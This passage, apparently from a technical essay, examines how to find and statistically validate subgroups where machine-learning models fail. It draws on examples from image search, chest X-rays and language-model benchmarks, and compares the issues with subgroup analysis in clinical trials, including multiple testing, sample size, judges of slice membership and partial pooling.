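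To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photos that might match it and confirmed up to 40 by eye. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the descriptions. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photos of the same object. By this standard, 51% were correct.

The result depends heavily on how they searched for matches and what they compared them with:

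| Source of the slice | Compared with 100 typical photos | Compared with all photos of the object | Different search for matches, compared with all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Typical photos are often easy ones. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 typical photos but only 58% overall. If it detected 60% in photos that match some description, that would be 28 points below its rate on typical photos but slightly above its overall rate. This may be why students who saw only random errors still seemed to be right about a third of the time.

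Nobody checked the descriptions on all matching photos, so the true success rate is unknown. The samples were also small. The standard error of a gap is around eight points with 40 matching photos and around 12 points with 15, so some descriptions that passed the 20-point mark probably have a real gap well below 20 points. Still, Domino did better than random errors by every method, which is good evidence that its slices help people.

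Descriptions that fitted most of the photos in a slice were no more likely to be correct. The students marked which photos in each slice fitted their own description. When at least 15 of the 20 fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Both tools tend to select photos that the model got wrong, so a slice full of giraffes standing near people may leave out the many such giraffes that the model detected. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

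### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 223,228 chest X-rays and a model built to detect enlarged hearts. They used a simplified version of Domino that needs the embedding and the model's predictions but not the true labels, so a hospital could also apply it to new patients without a diagnosis. They fitted it to 22,263 X-rays and used it to sort a separate set of 22,281 into 15 subgroups, labelled A0 to A14. They then compared each subgroup with the other X-rays in that set and applied a Bonferroni correction.

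The study follows the trial statisticians' advice in these respects, and the accuracy gaps it found are too large to be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 subgroups (the abstract gives 0.90 as the upper figure), compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for groups based on recorded facts. In 11 of the 15 subgroups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the cases outside the subgroup.

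Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on images where they knew which subgroups it should find. They added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common among patients with enlarged hearts. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the marks. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks without any information about them, and revealed gaps that an analysis of one mark alone would have missed.

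The model's accuracy is lowest in subgroup A5, at 0.61. Its sensitivity there (the share of enlarged hearts that it detects) is 0.98, and its specificity (the share of normal hearts that it calls normal) is 0.02. The model called almost every heart in A5 enlarged, and it was right 61% of the time because about 61% of them were. The only description that Bissoto and colleagues could find for A5 was "positive preds", meaning that the model gave these X-rays positive predictions.

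A5 may be just an ordinary sample of the model's positive calls. Over the whole test set, accuracy was 0.87, sensitivity 0.47 and specificity 0.94. These figures imply that about 15% of the hearts were enlarged, and that roughly 58% of the model's positive calls and 91% of its negative calls were right. Accuracy in A5 was 61%, about the same as for positive calls in general. The 26-point gap between A5 and the whole test set mostly reflects that the model is more reliable when it labels a heart normal than when it labels one enlarged.

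Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in how common enlarged hearts are can't explain all the gaps, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC also vary between subgroups. That argument doesn't work for A5, because it contains only positive calls, and any such group has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero however good the model is. AUC also tends to fall when a group's patients have similar scores, so A5's AUC of 0.67 is weak evidence too.

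Grouping many of the enlarged hearts that the model detected into A5 necessarily lowers sensitivity among the remaining X-rays. Sensitivity is below the overall 0.47 in 11 of the other 14 subgroups. It is 0.10 in A0, which contains a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index (BMI). Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a human reader. But sensitivity was 0.48 among all men and 0.47 among all patients with a BMI over 40, about the same as overall. It could still be lower among obese men, but the result in A0 doesn't establish that.

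The evidence about pacemakers is similarly thin. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in A10, which had the second-lowest accuracy, and inferred that the model relied on them. They then retrained the model to do better on its worst group, using membership of A10 as the group label. Among 200 X-rays that other researchers had checked for pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, a handful of changed predictions would be enough to produce that rise. Even before retraining, the model did no worse on the pacemaker cases than on the whole test set, where its balanced accuracy was also 70%. Comparing the model's predictions on each X-ray and on a copy with the pacemaker digitally removed would test more directly whether the model relies on pacemakers.

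### Slices that depend on the model's output

A holdout set can't expose the problem with A5. The slicing rule uses the model's predictions, so it will select positive calls from any new set of X-rays, and their accuracy will be just as low. Bissoto and colleagues repeated the search with an embedding network trained on medical images and again got a subgroup of positive calls, with an accuracy of 0.61. Both searches used the same predictions, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

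Trialists avoid subgroups whose membership was affected by the treatment, because they spoil the comparison between the arms. Similarly, the safest rule for slices is to define them only by what someone could know before running the model, though the reason is different. An error is a mismatch between a prediction and a label, so choosing examples by their predictions fixes one of the two in advance. Choosing them by both, as the original Domino does, can fully determine whether they are errors.

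One reasonable exception is when someone wants to know how far to trust a positive call, because the right comparison is then with other positive calls. Cherian and Candès did this when they compared how often defendants from different groups reoffended after COMPAS had labelled them high-risk. The same approach would compare A5's 61% with the 58% for positive calls in general.

Developers can use the model's predictions to form the clusters, which helps the search find failures, as long as they then assign the holdout X-rays by embedding alone. If a cluster still has a gap among those X-rays, its images have something in common besides the model's answer. Alternatively, developers can compare each X-ray in the cluster with X-rays outside it that got the same score. Either check might have shown that A5 is a real failure, which its published accuracy can't show.

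### Families too large to list

No correction for multiple tests would remove A5's gap, because chance didn't cause it. When chance is the problem, statistical guarantees can cover even infinitely many slices, as long as the rules that define them come from a fixed family, such as "all ranges of age".

Checking only a short list of groups can miss large failures. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of older men and 20% of younger women, but never on older women or younger men. If these four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for each of men, women, older people and younger people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Michael Kearns and colleagues, studies how an auditor could search a whole family of groups for this kind of failure. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making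 models fairer often worked for the listed groups but left substantial disparities in combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that a model treats differently is equivalent to the known learning problem of finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but 75% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guesses "approved" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the worst case, no fast method is likely to find the best rule in a rich family, although ordinary machine learning methods often do well in practice. So a model may still have a failure slice even if a search finds none.

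The amount of data an auditor needs depends on the complexity of the family of slices. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can divide in every possible way. It is two for ranges of a single attribute, such as age. An age range can pick out both of two patients, either one or neither, but it can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three without the one in between. The VC dimension is 513 for straight cuts through an embedding of 512 numbers. In a test set of 513 images, some straight cut will almost always separate the model's errors perfectly from its correct answers, even if the errors are random.

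Cherian and Candès prove that their simultaneous bounds also hold for infinite families of slices, provided that the VC dimension is finite and the test set is large enough. This is possible because many slices contain exactly the same test examples. For instance, 10,000 patients have at most 10,000 different ages, so age ranges can select only about 50 million different groups of them. Applying Bonferroni's correction to the number of different groups gives a rough idea of how much wider the bounds must be. The table uses the running example, with 10,000 test examples, an error rate of 10% and a slice that contains a quarter of the examples.

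| Family | Measured gap needed |
|---|---|
| One slice, chosen in advance | 1.1 points |
| 800 listed slices | 2.7 points |
| All ranges of one attribute | About 4.3 points |
| All descriptions of up to ten words | About 10 points |
| All straight cuts through an embedding of 512 numbers | Impossible: even a slice with all 1,000 errors would not be significant |

The row for descriptions assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which allows about 10⁴⁰ descriptions, most of them nonsense. It also assumes that a fixed procedure decides which images match each description. A developer could then let a language model study the errors for any length of time and propose any description of up to ten words, and a gap of more than 10 points in a slice this large would still be significant on the same data. Small slices need a much larger gap. In a slice of 100 examples, the model being tested would have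 to get about 67 wrong.

These figures are crude because Bonferroni's correction ignores the overlap between slices. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap accounts for this overlap but still needs a fair amount of data. In one of their simulations, they looked for ranges of a single attribute in which a model's average squared error was below a tolerance. The better version of their bounds certified only 15% of the ranges that met the tolerance with 100 examples, 43% with 400, and 74% with 1,600.

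To flag failures in an infinite family of slices, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data and using one half to produce a short list of interpretable slices, such as the leaves of a decision tree. An auditor can then test those slices on the other half and correct for a dozen tests instead of 50 million.

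## Testing a described slice on new examples

A developer who notices pacemakers in a cluster of misread X-rays can test whether they are linked to the errors by collecting new X-rays with and without pacemakers and comparing the model's error rates. This tests the description rather than the cluster, which matters because only about half of the descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study passed the study's check. Collecting new examples this way is also the closest thing in model evaluation to a repeat trial such as PRAISE-2.

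### The protocol

1. Write down the description, the comparison group and the tolerance. "X-rays with a pacemaker" needs a ruling on implanted defibrillators, which look similar. A developer who settles such cases after seeing the errors can often make the gap larger.
2. Decide who or what judges membership, and hide the model's answers from them. The judge could be a radiologist, a keyword rule or a language model with fixed instructions. Hiding the answers stops the judge from sorting X-rays by whether the model got them wrong.
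3. Gather new examples from the setting that the claim is about, without looking at errors. This rules out the luck that drew attention to the slice in the first place. The developer can collect extra pacemaker X-rays, but not extra X-rays that the model found hard.
4. Establish the correct answers, again without the model's output. Otherwise people may recheck a label only when the model disagrees with it, which hides some errors and leaves others.
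5. Run the model once and test whether the gap exceeds the tolerance. A single test needs no correction, however many slices the original search went through.

Suppose the model is wrong on 25% of X-rays with a pacemaker and 10% of those without, and the developer tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points. The developer needs about 170 X-rays of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is larger than that.

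The first step can take several attempts. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a researcher who was interested in texts about gender. Many of the texts that the paper's tool selected merely contained words like "she", and the researcher realised that they were really interested in imbalances of power. It is fine to change the description at that point, but the texts that prompted the change can't also be used to test the new description.

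### When the judge gets membership wrong

Suppose a slice holds 10% of examples, and the model is wrong on 30% of the slice and 10% of everything else, a real gap of 20 percentage points. A judge correctly admits 80% of the slice's members and wrongly admits 5% of the other examples. Out of 1,000 examples, the judge admits 80 of the 100 members and 45 of the 900 others. Members make up 64% of the 125 admitted examples and 2.3% of the 875 rejected ones.

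If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, then

measured gap = real gap × (share of members among admitted examples − share of members among rejected examples)

This gives 20 × (0.64 − 0.023), or 12.3 points, and collecting more data won't recover the rest. The loss is larger for rare slices. If the slice held only 1% of examples, the same judge would admit about six non-members for every member, and the measured gap would be 2.7 points.

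A significant gap is still good evidence because unrelated mistakes can't create a gap, though they can hide one that exceeds the tolerance.

The judge's mistakes are more dangerous when they tend to fall on the same examples as the model's errors. For example, both might misclassify a sarcastic comment. In each row of this table, the judge still finds 80 of the 100 members and wrongly includes 45 others, and the model is wrong on 10% of examples outside the slice. The rows differ only in the real gap and in how much the judge's mistakes overlap with the model's.

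| Real gap | Model errors among the 45 wrongly admitted | Model errors among the 20 missed members | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4.5 (unrelated) | 6 (unrelated) | 12.3 points |
| 20 points | 18 | 6 (unrelated) | 24.7 points |
| 20 points | 4.5 (unrelated) | 20 | −0.5 points |
| None | 18 | 2 (unrelated) | 12.3 points |

The measured gap can therefore be the same whether the real gap is 20 points or zero, even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to measure the judge's error rate separately on examples the model got right and on examples the model got wrong.

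People can improve the measurement with little work by checking the 125 admitted examples and moving the non-members to the rejected group. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, this raises the measured gap to 19.6 points. Finding the missed members is harder, because a random sample of 100 rejected examples would contain only about two of them.

### How well language models judge membership

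Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, an early tool for this task. The user types a phrase such as "Muslim", and a language model labels each text in a dataset as related to it or not. A keyword rule is easier to reproduce but can miss nearly all the relevant texts. In a set of hotel-review texts, searching for "location" found only about 6% of the texts about location.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already labelled. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of admitted texts that belong in the slice with the share of members found. The most accurate fully automatic version averaged 71.6%. The judge in the example above would score 71%, so losing more than a third of a gap is realistic. Scores for individual slices ranged from 30% to 97%. Some of the low scores may understate the tool's accuracy, because when the researchers reread 40 texts counted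 as wrongly admitted, they decided that 24 did belong.

The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices when the labels determined which examples belonged to each slice. Using SemSlicer's judgments instead identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. For comments that mention Black people, for example, accuracy was 18.5 points below average using the labels and 14.5 points below using SemSlicer's judgments.

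The false alarm shows how related mistakes can make a slice look worse than it is. On a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, the model's accuracy was 70.6% for sentences about gay people, slightly above the average of 69.4%. In SemSlicer's version of that slice, it was 63.8%. The judge probably also admitted sentences about trans people, on which accuracy was only 53.3%. A slice combining the two groups would have an accuracy of about 63% and an F1 of about 70%, close to the 63.8% and 69.7% for SemSlicer's slice.

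The judge's instructions matter too, as Beesetty (2026) found in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. Twelve language models attempted maths word problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 sorted their failures into types. One type was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. This type describes outputs, so it couldn't define a slice of inputs, but in both cases a judge has to apply a written description.

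Native speakers judged a sample of the same answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judges compared | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 and native speakers | Is the answer correct? | 0.932 |
| Sonnet 5 and native speakers | Is the failure a collapse? | 0.093 |
| Two native speakers | Is the failure a collapse? | 0.659 |
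| Sonnet 5, given the speakers' instructions, and the second speaker | Is the failure a collapse? | 0.636 |

Two people could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could Sonnet 5 once it had their instructions, although the second row alone would suggest that the category is too vague to use. Under the original prompt, Sonnet 5's agreement with the second speaker on the answers used for the last row was only 0.147. That prompt defined the category more broadly, including parts of the problem that the model "invented". It also asked for evidence of every type of failure in every answer, gave no example, and told Sonnet 5 to judge against the answer key. Beesetty can't tell which of these differences caused the lower agreement.

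The two speakers worked from the same example, which may have increased their agreement. Their agreement was still too low to ignore membership errors. The judge that turned a 20-point gap into 12.3 points would have a kappa of 0.675 with the true membership, slightly higher than the kappa between the two speakers.

Another problem was that the original procedure assigned each failure only the first type that matched. Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one type, so the share classified as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the procedure checked the types. Asking a separate yes/no question about each description avoids this dependence on order.

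### Questions chosen because models fail them

Instead of waiting for new examples, a developer can have a language model write them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, present a tool that does this to find as many failures as possible. It starts from benchmark questions and grows a tree of new ones. At each step it either moves to an unexplored topic or writes a variation on an earlier question. To decide where to go next, it scores each branch by

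failure rate of its new questions + β × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches where the tested model keeps failing, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them. The question writer can use web search and run code to establish the right answer. The tool then clusters the failures, using the question and a description of the error. A language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. The pairs should help keep the description from becoming too broad.

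Five people checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with every automatic grading decision they reviewed. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions above 4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures shown.

These checks are useful, but even a small share of wrong reference answers can account for a large share of the failures. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions. If 6.4% of all the questions had wrong reference answers and the grader marked GPT-5.2 wrong on each of them, they would make up more than a fifth of its failures. The checks also don't test whether the model does worse on new questions that fit a description. Testing that would require writing questions from the description alone, along with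 comparable questions that don't fit it, and keeping all of them regardless of how the model answers.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups existing questions by which models fail them. It starts with 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and keeps the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. It clusters these mainly by their pass/fail pattern across 18 models, with a little weight on the questions' meaning, and uses GPT-5.4 to label each of the 25 clusters from five examples.

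To check the clusters, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other models, and predicted which ones the omitted model would mostly fail. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. This is evidence that the patterns extend to other models, but it is not evidence that the labels would hold for new questions.

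He also shuffled each model's results across the questions 1,000 times, and the clusters never fitted the shuffled results as well as they fitted the real results. But he didn't rerun the clustering on the shuffled results, so the test overstates the evidence.

Some of the failures probably come from faults in the grading. All four leading models failed 453 of 500 basic Python problems and 356 of 500 questions (71%) from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. If the four models had guessed independently, they would all have failed only about 32% of the MMLU questions. Clustering can't distinguish a weakness that the models share from a fault in the grader, since both produce the same pattern of failures.

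Neither method's error rates apply to ordinary use. Suppose a model fails half of questions about tax law and 5% of other questions, and tax law makes up 2% of what users ask. Its error rate in ordinary use is 5.9%. A search that devotes 60% of its questions to tax law, because it finds failures there, will produce an error rate of 32%. Huang and colleagues' results also depend on which model writes the questions. Across the same four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% of those written by GPT-5.2 and 56% of those written by Llama 3.3.

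Saban's filter has a similar effect. It kept only the 39 questions, out of 500 from a science benchmark, that at least one of the leading models failed. If one of those models failed 20 questions, its error rate would be 4% on all 500 but 51% on the 39. Either method can suggest a description, but measuring the gap requires examples that were not selected for failure.

### Changing only the described feature

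If a model does worse on new X-rays with pacemakers, the pacemakers may still not be the cause. A more direct test is to change only the described feature and run the model on both versions. Suppose a developer digitally removes the pacemaker from 200 X-rays. The model gets 30 of them right only without the pacemaker and 10 right only with it, so removal raises accuracy by 10 points. If pacemakers made no difference, each of those 40 X-rays would be equally likely to favour either version, and 30 or more would favour removal only about 0.1% of the time.

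It is hard to change one feature of an example without changing something else that matters. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) edited film reviews, news stories and software issue reports to see whether small language models would classify them differently. In film reviews, deleting the word that most influenced one model changed its prediction 17.57% of the time. The rate fell to 1.71% when they counted only edits that passed automatic checks for unchanged meaning and natural wording. Many of the excluded prediction changes were probably reasonable, since a review that loses the word "superb" is less positive.

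Their check on meaning was also lenient, requiring only an estimated 8% probability that each version implied the other. One of their sample edits changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and easily passes. Chen and Besenk report that people judged 94.7% of the passing edits to have kept the correct label. Their published counts, as labelled, give only 73%, so they may have mixed up two columns or two measures.

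A test of cause also needs control edits. After the checks, predictions changed in 4.63% of cases on average when a language model reworded or removed the most influential word, and in 3.91% when it did the same to a randomly chosen word. Most of the changes therefore had little to do with which word it edited. For the pacemaker test, the developer could digitally alter a patch of the same size elsewhere in each X-ray and see how often that changes the model's answer.

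Some edits did reveal shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", a news agency's tag, from a headline about European stocks changed the topic that a model assigned. The tag has no bearing on the topic, so this is good evidence that the model relied on it. But relying on the tag may help the model with most stories, so stories with the tag aren't necessarily a failure slice, and failures are a greater concern among stories without it.

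### From the test set to deployment

A slice can pass a test on new examples and still not hold where people use the model. One reason is that the examples may share a defect. In the maths benchmark that Beesetty used, one problem is to find the percentage of puppies with spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations of both versions of this problem leave out that 702 of the puppies are spotted. The answer key gives 89%, but the translated text supports 11%, and all 12 models failed both versions in both languages.

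These were the only Bengali problems in the study, so "questions in Bengali" would have been a slice with a 100% error rate. A holdout set from the same source would have confirmed that slice, but Bengali questions from another source could have shown that the translation was at fault.

The mix of cases within a slice can also change, which can change the slice's error rate even when the description, the model and its error rate for each kind of patient stay the same. Suppose a model misreads 30% of X-rays of intensive care patients with pacemakers and 10% of all other X-rays. If 80% of a hospital's pacemaker X-rays come from intensive care, the model's error rate is 16 percentage points higher on X-rays with pacemakers than on those without. If 20% do, the difference is four points.

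The judge's accuracy may also change from site to site. A language model that finds pacemaker patients by reading doctors' notes may miss more of them where the notes are shorter. The measured gap would then shrink even if the real one didn't, so each new site needs its own check of who belongs to the slice.

Testing more patients from one hospital makes that hospital's estimate more precise but provides almost no information about how much the gap varies between hospitals. If the real gaps have a standard deviation of eight points across hospitals, one hospital's gap will typically differ from the average by about eight points, however many patients it tests. With 16 randomly chosen hospitals, the standard error of the average falls to about two points. But the gap at any particular hospital could still be far from that average, so a hospital that wants to know the gap for its own patients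 should run the test on their X-rays.

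## Missed failures, small slices and the cost of each error

A hospital that tests a model on its own X-rays may have only a hundred from patients with pacemakers. With so few images, a test strict enough to prevent false reports will miss most real failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on the last premise of the argument for borrowing trial methods, which is that false reports and missed failures do about as much harm here as they do in trials.

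### How many examples a slice needs

For a given chance of detecting a gap, the slice has to contain about this many examples:

examples needed in the slice ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / ((1 − q) × gap²)

Here p is the error rate and q is the slice's share of the test set. The measured gap must reach z₁ standard errors to be significant, where z₁ is 1.64 for a single test at the 5% level and 3.84 with a Bonferroni correction for 800 slices. The term z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80% power.

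Suppose the error rate is 10%, the real gap is five points, and the slice contains a tenth of the test set. With the correction, the formula gives (3.84 + 0.84)² × 0.09 / (0.9 × 0.0025), or about 880 examples. The table compares slices of different sizes.

| Slice's share of the test set | Slice examples needed, one planned test | Slice examples needed, 800 tests | Whole test set needed, 800 tests |
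|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 1,050 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 250 | 880 | 8,800 |
| 1% | 220 | 800 | 80,000 |

These numbers are too low, because errors vary more in a slice with a higher error rate. Correcting for this multiplies the data needed by about 3.5, but the rarity of a slice matters far more. A developer with 10,000 examples has more than enough data for a slice that contains a quarter of them, but far too little for one that contains 1%.

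As calculated earlier, a slice of 100 examples needs a measured gap of about 12 points to pass Bonferroni's correction, or 14 by an exact calculation. A real gap of five points would pass about 1% of the time, and a real gap of ten points about 19%. The real gap has to be about 17 points to have an 80% chance of passing. The search therefore misses about four-fifths of slices this size with a real gap of ten points, while a trial with 80% power misses a fifth of real effects of the size it was designed to find.

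### Why interactions need more patients

Trialists have an even harder time with interactions. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them on the drug, and two subgroups of equal size. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from half the patients. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the patients. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard errors are

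overall effect: 2σ / √N

interaction: 4σ / √N

An interaction is the difference in a drug's effect between two subgroups. If the subgroups are the same size, its estimate has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so a trial needs four times as many to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size. But interactions are often smaller. If a drug improves a score by 25 points in one subgroup and 15 in the other, the overall effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, so the trial needs 16 times as many patients. If the drug works in only one subgroup, the interaction is twice the overall effect, and the trial needs no extra patients.

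A trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. Gelman also calculates that the interaction estimates that reach significance in such a trial will overstate the true interaction more than threefold, on average.

A trial needs even more patients when its subgroups are unequal in size. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) shows that the number needed is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is one subgroup's share of the patients. If a subgroup contains a tenth of the patients, the trial needs 2.8 times as many as it would with an even split.

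Investigators can overlook this when they plan a trial. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* describes a trial of hormone treatment for male infertility in about 860 participants. That gives an 80% chance of detecting an overall rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%. The investigators also expect enough power to detect a ten-point difference in the treatment's effect between two groups of patients. By the formula above, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 30%, even if the groups are the same size. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, an interaction test in a trial this small can falsely suggest that the treatment works equally well for everyone.

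Small slices are the main obstacle for developers, who can largely avoid the fourfold increase in sample size that interaction tests need. One model's gap is a difference between two averages, so if the slice is half the test set, the gap is as easy to detect as an overall treatment effect of the same size. Comparing two models' gaps does test an interaction, but running both models on the same examples removes most of the increase. If one model is right and the other is wrong on 10% of examples, the comparison needs only slightly more data than measuring one model's gap does in the running example.

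### 158 subgroups in intensive care

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) shows that even with a lot of data, a careful audit can establish little about small groups. The study compared two models that predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a simpler logistic regression. Both were tested on 50,650 admissions, using 158 subgroups chosen in advance.

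The study ranks subgroups by a "vulnerability index", which combines how much the models differ in a subgroup with how many of its patients die:

V = 0.25 × D + 0.25 × M + 0.5 × D × M

D is the difference between the two models' AUCs in the subgroup, divided by 0.30. M is 1 − exp(−3 × death rate). If the AUCs differ by 0.15 and 20% of patients die, D is 0.5, M is 0.45 and V is 0.35. If the AUCs are equal, V is still 0.11 because the death rate is so high. Unlike an ordinary p-value, the index takes the stakes into account, but it measures disagreement between the models rather than failure, so it can miss a weakness they share.

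A subgroup counted as high priority only if there was statistical evidence that V was above 0.25 and that the AUCs differed by more than 0.05. To correct for testing 158 subgroups, Adu Bonsu used a bootstrap method that allows for their overlap. No subgroup qualified, with or without the correction.

Heart patients aged 80 or over came closest to qualifying. Their V was 0.307, but there were only 581 of them, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397, so it remains undecided whether their true V is above the threshold. If the true value is 0.307, it would take about 2,300 such patients for an 80% chance of passing even an uncorrected test. The 3,386 heart patients of all ages also failed to qualify, but their V was 0.193, with an interval from 0.163 to 0.223, which is good evidence that it is below the threshold.

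Most of the subgroups were too small to give a reliable answer. Three-quarters of those defined by one trait had adequate statistical power, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

The usual formulas were also inaccurate in small groups. In simulations with 25 patients and no real difference between the models, the method detected a difference 60.6% of the time, about twice the 29.2% that large-sample theory predicted. Both rates are far above the usual 5%. Theory and simulation agreed more closely from about 200 patients. A strict correction can't fix this, because the p-values it uses are wrong.

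The rankings may be unstable too. The subgroups' ranking by V on the test data barely correlated (0.03) with their ranking by AUC difference on separate data. However, V also depends on death rates, so this comparison probably exaggerates the instability.

### Pulling noisy estimates together

Corrections for multiple tests raise the bar for reporting a gap, but they don't change the estimate of the gap itself, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out in a study of patient clusters. Partial pooling does change it. It assumes that the slices have something in common and moves each noisy estimate towards the average:

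pooled gap = average gap + (ω² / (ω² + s²)) × (measured gap − average gap)

Here ω is the standard deviation of the real gaps across slices, which the analyst estimates from the data, and s is the standard error of the slice's measured gap. Suppose the real gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of three points. In a slice of 100 examples, s is also about three points, so a measured gap of eight points shrinks to four. In a slice of 2,500 examples, the same gap shrinks only to 7.6.

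Pooling therefore counteracts the inflation from picking the worst-looking slices. It can also give the probability that a gap exceeds the tolerance. For the slice of 100 with a measured gap of eight points, there is about a one in three chance that the real gap is above five points. Few developers would ignore that chance of a serious failure, even though the slice's p-value of about 0.004 is far above the Bonferroni cut-off.

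Henderson and colleagues applied partial pooling to the heart failure trial SOLVD, dividing patients into 12 subgroups by age, sex and ejection fraction. Three subgroups seemed to do worse on the drug when analyzed separately, but all 12 seemed to benefit after pooling. The smallest estimated reduction in the rate of death or hospital admission was about 11%, compared with 26% on average.

This simple version of pooling assumes that nobody has a reason to expect any particular subgroup to differ from the rest. It also treats the subgroups as separate, but slices such as "over 80" and "over 80 and admitted by ambulance" overlap.

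In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use a regression to estimate a model's performance for each group. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, adds together a term for each of the three traits and one for the exact combination. The regression is fitted with the lasso, a standard technique that penalises large terms and sets many of them to zero. With no penalty, every group gets its own separate estimate, while a very heavy penalty gives them all the same one. The method chooses the penalty whose estimates best predict data left out of the fit.

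They tried this with hospital records of diabetes patients and a model that predicts readmission. They drew test sets of 5,000 admissions and treated a pool of 73,988 admissions as the ground truth. Race, age and sex defined 32 groups. Nearly half of them had fewer than 25 patients in the test set, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had only six.

The regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower. Two older methods that only pull each group's estimate towards the average, which is called shrinkage, did nearly as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from shrinkage.

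Those results are averages over groups, though, and a method that is better on average can be worse for the outliers, which are the slices a search for failures is meant to find. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, explain that pooling reduces random variation but adds bias. In the example with 100 examples per slice, pooling gives a more accurate estimate, on average, if the real gap is below about 5.2 points. If the real gap is 15 points, the pooled estimate averages 7.5, and its typical error is about 7.6 points, compared with three without pooling.

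Trial subgroups have the same problem. In simulations from *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), every shrinkage method had lower overall error than separate estimates, but the separate estimates had less bias and more reliable confidence intervals.

When Herlihy and colleagues analysed five commercial speech recognition systems, Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. The regression moved both groups' estimates towards the middle. The shift was larger when they averaged each person's recordings, because this reduced the 4,282 recordings to 105 speaker averages. Nobody knows the true error rates, so the adjusted figures could be more accurate or could understate the error rates for Black men.

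The risk is greatest for failures that depend on a combination of traits. If a model fails only on older men and younger women, as in the fairness gerrymandering example, the terms for age and sex can both be zero. Only the terms for the combinations then capture the failure, and the penalty may remove them if the groups are small.

A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the raw gap beside the pooled one. Fairall and Glinnan recommend showing the results for a range of pooling strengths. If a slice looks bad only with weak pooling, it needs more data before anyone dismisses it.

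### An hour's review or an injured patient

Trial designers who accept a 5% risk of a false claim and a 20% risk of a missed effect treat the false claim as the worse error. That makes sense for a new drug, since a false claim can lead doctors to give thousands of people a useless treatment. But checking a false failure slice may take someone an hour of looking at X-rays, while missing a real one may leave a model overlooking collapsed lungs for years. On this argument, safety work should set a stricter limit on missed slices than on false ones.

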